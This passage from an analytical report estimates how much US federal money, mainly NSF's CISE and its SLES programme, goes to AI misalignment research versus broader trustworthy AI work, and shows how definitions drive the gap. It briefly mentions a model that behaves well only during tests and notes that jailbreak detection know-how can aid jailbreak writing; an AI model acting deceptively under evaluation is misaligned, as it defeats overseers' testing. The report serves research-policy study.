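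### Splitting the gap into factors

Starting with a high total and changing one choice at a time shows which choices matter most. CISE's $344 million of AI funding, multiplied by the 18% with any trustworthy AI aim, is $62 million. Including the other agencies might quadruple that to $248 million.

Extending the total from CISE to all federal agencies multiplies it by about four, but that factor is an assumption. CISE accounts for about half of NSF's AI funding, so including the rest of NSF at the same rate doubles the total. NITRD's total for all agencies is 4.7 times its figure for NSF. If the other agencies fund trustworthy AI at a quarter of NSF's rate, adding them nearly doubles the total again.

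Each choice multiplies the total by some factor, so a logarithmic scale is the fairest way to compare the choices. On this scale, the length of a change is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old. A tenfold change has a length of 1, whether from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. When two changes are combined, their lengths add.

| Choice | High setting | Low setting | New total, $ million | Ratio | Length |
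|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any trustworthy AI aim, 18% | Misalignment by stated aim, 0.5% | 6.9 | 36 | 1.56 |
| Discount weight | 1 for adjacent work | 0.1 for adjacent work | 31 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Agencies covered | All | CISE only | 62 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Search recall | 100% | 60% | 149 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Accounting year | All money committed | New awards only | 181 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Co-funding | Private money left in | A quarter removed | 186 | 1.3 | 0.12 |

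The 0.5% and the recall of 60% are illustrative. The accounting ratio comes from NSF's fiscal 2025, when the agency spent about $8.2 billion and made new awards with budgets totaling about $6 billion. The co-funding row applies SLES's private share to everything, which certainly overstates private co-funding.

Changing every assumption at once lowers the total from $248 million to about $570,000, a ratio of roughly 440, or 2.64 orders of magnitude. The discount doesn't affect this calculation, because a narrow definition leaves no adjacent work to discount. In effect, the discount weight moves the total between the narrow definition (a weight of 0) and the wide one (a weight of 1).

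Definition therefore accounts for 1.56 of the 2.64 orders of magnitude, or about 59% of the gap. This share doesn't depend much on the invented 0.5%. If misalignment research were 1% of AI funding, definition would account for 54% of the gap, and if it were 0.1%, for 68%. If every agency funded trustworthy AI at NSF's rate, the ratio for agency coverage would rise to 9.6, or 0.98 orders of magnitude, still well short of definition's 1.56.

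Accounting appears to matter little in this example because the portfolio is large, and old and new awards roughly balance. It can matter far more for a single programme, such as the National AI Research Institutes. According to NITRD, agencies put $118.5 million into the institutes in fiscal 2023 and $69 million in fiscal 2024. Most of the drop was at the Agriculture Department, whose funding fell from $40 million to $8 million. The department had probably booked the full cost of two institutes in fiscal 2023, since each could get up to $20 million over five years.

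### What better records could settle

Even if every agency released a complete file on each award, with the full application, every payment and a timesheet for in-house staff, people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about what to count.

Recall is a question of fact, since the estimator could read every file. So are the private share of SLES and the amount that CAISI's staff spend testing models for deception. Some of these facts are hard to get even for official bodies. For fiscal 2024, NITRD's older table gives $3.01 billion for AI research, including supplemental funds, and its newer one gives $3.91 billion, about 30% more. The fiscal 2023 edition of NITRD's annual report was also the first to include all unclassified defence programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas*. Comparing it with earlier editions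 could therefore make wider coverage look like growth in spending.

The accounting method is a convention, so two people who choose different methods don't really disagree. Either can convert the other's total if the payment dates are available.

With perfect records and one accounting method, the low end of the example's range would rise from $570,000 to $6.9 million, and the high end would stay at $248 million. The remaining 36-fold gap comes entirely from the difference between the two definitions.

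It is harder to say whether the discount weight is a matter of fact or judgement. In 20 years, historians of science may be able to say how much research on adversarial images helped with misalignment. But grant files don't contain the answer, so anyone making an estimate today would have to use judgement even with better records.

#### Eleven awards, two totals

The first round of SLES shows how far apart two people can be when they have exactly the same list. NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, with a short summary of each. Most concern machines in unfamiliar or dangerous conditions:

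- The University of Wisconsin–Madison would detect data unlike anything a system met in training.
- Virginia Tech and Berkeley would stress-test learning systems that run power grids.
- The University of Virginia would look for rare road scenarios that make self-driving software fail.
- Princeton would build a supervisor that watches robots and steps in when they act unsafely.
- Harvard would develop mathematical assurances that generative AI won't stray from its intended behaviour.
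- UCLA and the University of Illinois would check generative systems against safety constraints, and "align AI systems with human values" is one of several promised benefits.

A strict reader might count only Harvard's project, the only one whose summary is mainly about departures from intended behaviour. If the awards were equal, that reader's total would be about $1 million.

A second reader might define alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", the working definition that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes to much current research. The Consensus explains that scientists study behaviour because they don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It also describes robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended across a broad range of circumstances, so robustness research is alignment research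 under this definition. All 11 projects count, and the total is $10.9 million, 11 times the first total.

The two readers agree on the awards, the amounts, the year and the agency, but disagree on what to count. Learning the exact size of Harvard's award would change the ratio to about 7 if it was $1.5 million or 14 if it was $800,000, but would not settle that disagreement.

A third reader might count all of Harvard's project and half of each of the Princeton and UCLA projects, for a total of about $2 million. That still gives the round a weight of only 0.18, below the 0.25 that the strict programme total for fiscal 2026 uses for SLES. If both rounds got the strict reader's weight of 0.09, SLES would add about $0.4 million that year instead of $1.1 million. NSF's summaries are very short, though, and the abstracts might justify a higher weight.

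### Small totals and neglect

People often treat a small total as proof that a field is neglected. The forum post *Why does the US spend less than $0.1 billion/year on AI alignment/safety?* starts from such a total. The figure in its title is right for most rows of the first table but wrong for some rows with broader definitions, so readers can't check the claim without knowing what spending it counts.

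Even with a definition, a small federal total would not show that the field is neglected. A field is neglected if good work goes undone for lack of money, and the total doesn't include the proposals that agencies turned down. Suppose one agency spends $5 million on a subject because it received only five strong proposals and funded them all. Another spends $50 million on a different subject and rejects 200 strong proposals. The second subject is more neglected, despite getting ten times as much money.

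NSF expected to fund about 18% of research grant proposals across all fields in fiscal 2025. If it funded a smaller share of misalignment proposals than of other proposals with equally high ratings, that would be evidence of neglect. A low number of misalignment proposals would suggest a different problem, such as too few researchers in the field, or researchers who don't apply because they don't expect NSF to be interested.

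The estimator would also need to know what other funders pay for, because private donations could make the field grow quickly even if federal spending were tiny. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors, reports that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been involved for a long time. A field that depends on so few donors might be well funded one year and short of money the next, which is a reason to want federal funding even if the current total is adequate.

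Economic theory gives some support to the claim that this research is neglected. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that companies invest less in research than would be best for society, because many of the benefits go to others. Its example is interpretability, which has limited short-term returns for any one company. This is a good reason to expect underinvestment, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. AI companies have still put a lot of money into interpretability.

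A spending total also doesn't show whether more money would help. In the forum discussion, one participant suggested that nobody knows how to spend more and asked what $0.1 billion a year had produced. A counterargument was that if alignment research has a 50% chance of being useful, its expected benefit per dollar is halved, but the right amount to spend doesn't drop to zero. That seems correct, and it means the case for more funding depends on the expected benefit of the next dollar.

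### Large totals and coverage

The opposite inference is at least as weak. An official could add up every award that aims at trustworthy AI, get $248 million, and conclude that the government is funding enough misalignment research. But all of that money could be going to work on sensor noise, privacy and biased hiring software, and none to detecting a model that behaves well only during tests.

A breakdown by problem would help, but some of the money in the right category may also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that foundations, governments and AI companies fund alignment research without any common check on how closely each project is tied to progress in capabilities. Interpretability in particular has no accepted test of this kind. Knowing how to detect a jailbreak, a prompt that gets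 around a model's safeguards, can also help someone write one. These arguments don't measure what fraction of the money has this problem, but they do show that the fraction could be substantial without affecting the total.

To judge coverage, a funder would need roughly the information that *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists as relevant to choosing what to support: how promising the approach is, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution is well placed to do it. The institution matters for federal money because so much of it goes to universities. The study suggests that academia might be particularly good at mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a model's internal computations. Giving universities ten million dollars for that work could achieve more than giving them the same amount for experiments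 that need a company's unreleased models.

Results matter as well as spending. If 20 teams have spent $20 million on one method that doesn't work on current systems, the problem is still open.

### Reporting a range for each definition

Estimates are most useful when each definition has its own row and range. Each range should cover uncertainty about facts, such as sampling error or missed awards, but not differences between definitions. Readers can then choose the row that fits their question.

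Here is an example for CISE in fiscal 2021, in millions of dollars. The ranges are 95% intervals that assume 300 AI awards of equal size in the Federation's sample:

| Definition | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment by stated aim | No published count | 0–3.4, if the sample contained none |
| Mainly interpretability | 6.9 | 3.2–15 |
| Mainly interpretability or robustness | 28 | 19–40 |
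| Any trustworthy AI aim | 62 | 48–78 |

The estimator should state below the table the assumptions that could change the figures in each row. The ranges here don't account for sorting mistakes or the uneven size of real awards. The table excludes other directorates, other agencies and classified work, and it combines shares from five years of awards with funding from a single year.

Averaging the rows would be a mistake. The midpoint between $3.4 million and $62 million is about $33 million, which is far too high for misalignment research and too low for trustworthy AI.

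A range for the whole government has to combine several uncertain facts. Taking the worst case for all of them gives a wider range than the evidence justifies, because the errors probably won't all point the same way. In the factor table, agency coverage, recall and co-funding have lengths of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.12. The worst cases together give a nearly ninefold range. If the errors are independent, a better approximation squares the lengths, adds them and takes the square root:

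√(0.60² + 0.22² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.65

A length of 0.65 corresponds to a ratio of about 4.5. The true ratio is probably between 4.5 and 9, because the errors are not fully independent. Agencies that write one-line descriptions are hard to search, and their spending is also the hardest to estimate in other ways.

The headline should include the definition. "CISE spent $3 million to $15 million in fiscal 2021 on research mainly about interpretability" is longer than "the government spends $7 million on AI safety", but readers can check it, and it stays accurate when someone quotes it without the table.
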